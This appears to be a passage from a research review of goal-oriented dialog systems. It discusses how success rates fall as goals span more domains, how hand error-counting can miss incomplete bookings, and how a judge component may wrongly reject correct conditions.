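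Goals with several parts also give a system more ways to fail. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested a similar system of rules and retrieved sentences, which succeeded on 87% of goals with one domain, 78% with two and 69% with three. An agent that books the right hotel but not the train fails the whole conversation. The annotators counting errors by hand, however, would find no hallucination, contradiction or broken condition unless they treated the missing train as one.

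The judge may cause some failures by rejecting correct conditions, as in Dey and colleagues' trade-off. Zhao and colleagues report how many errors remained after the check but not how many good proposals it rejected. Labelling the failed conversations for missing bookings, unanswered requests and wrongly rejected conditions would show how much each contributes to the failures.
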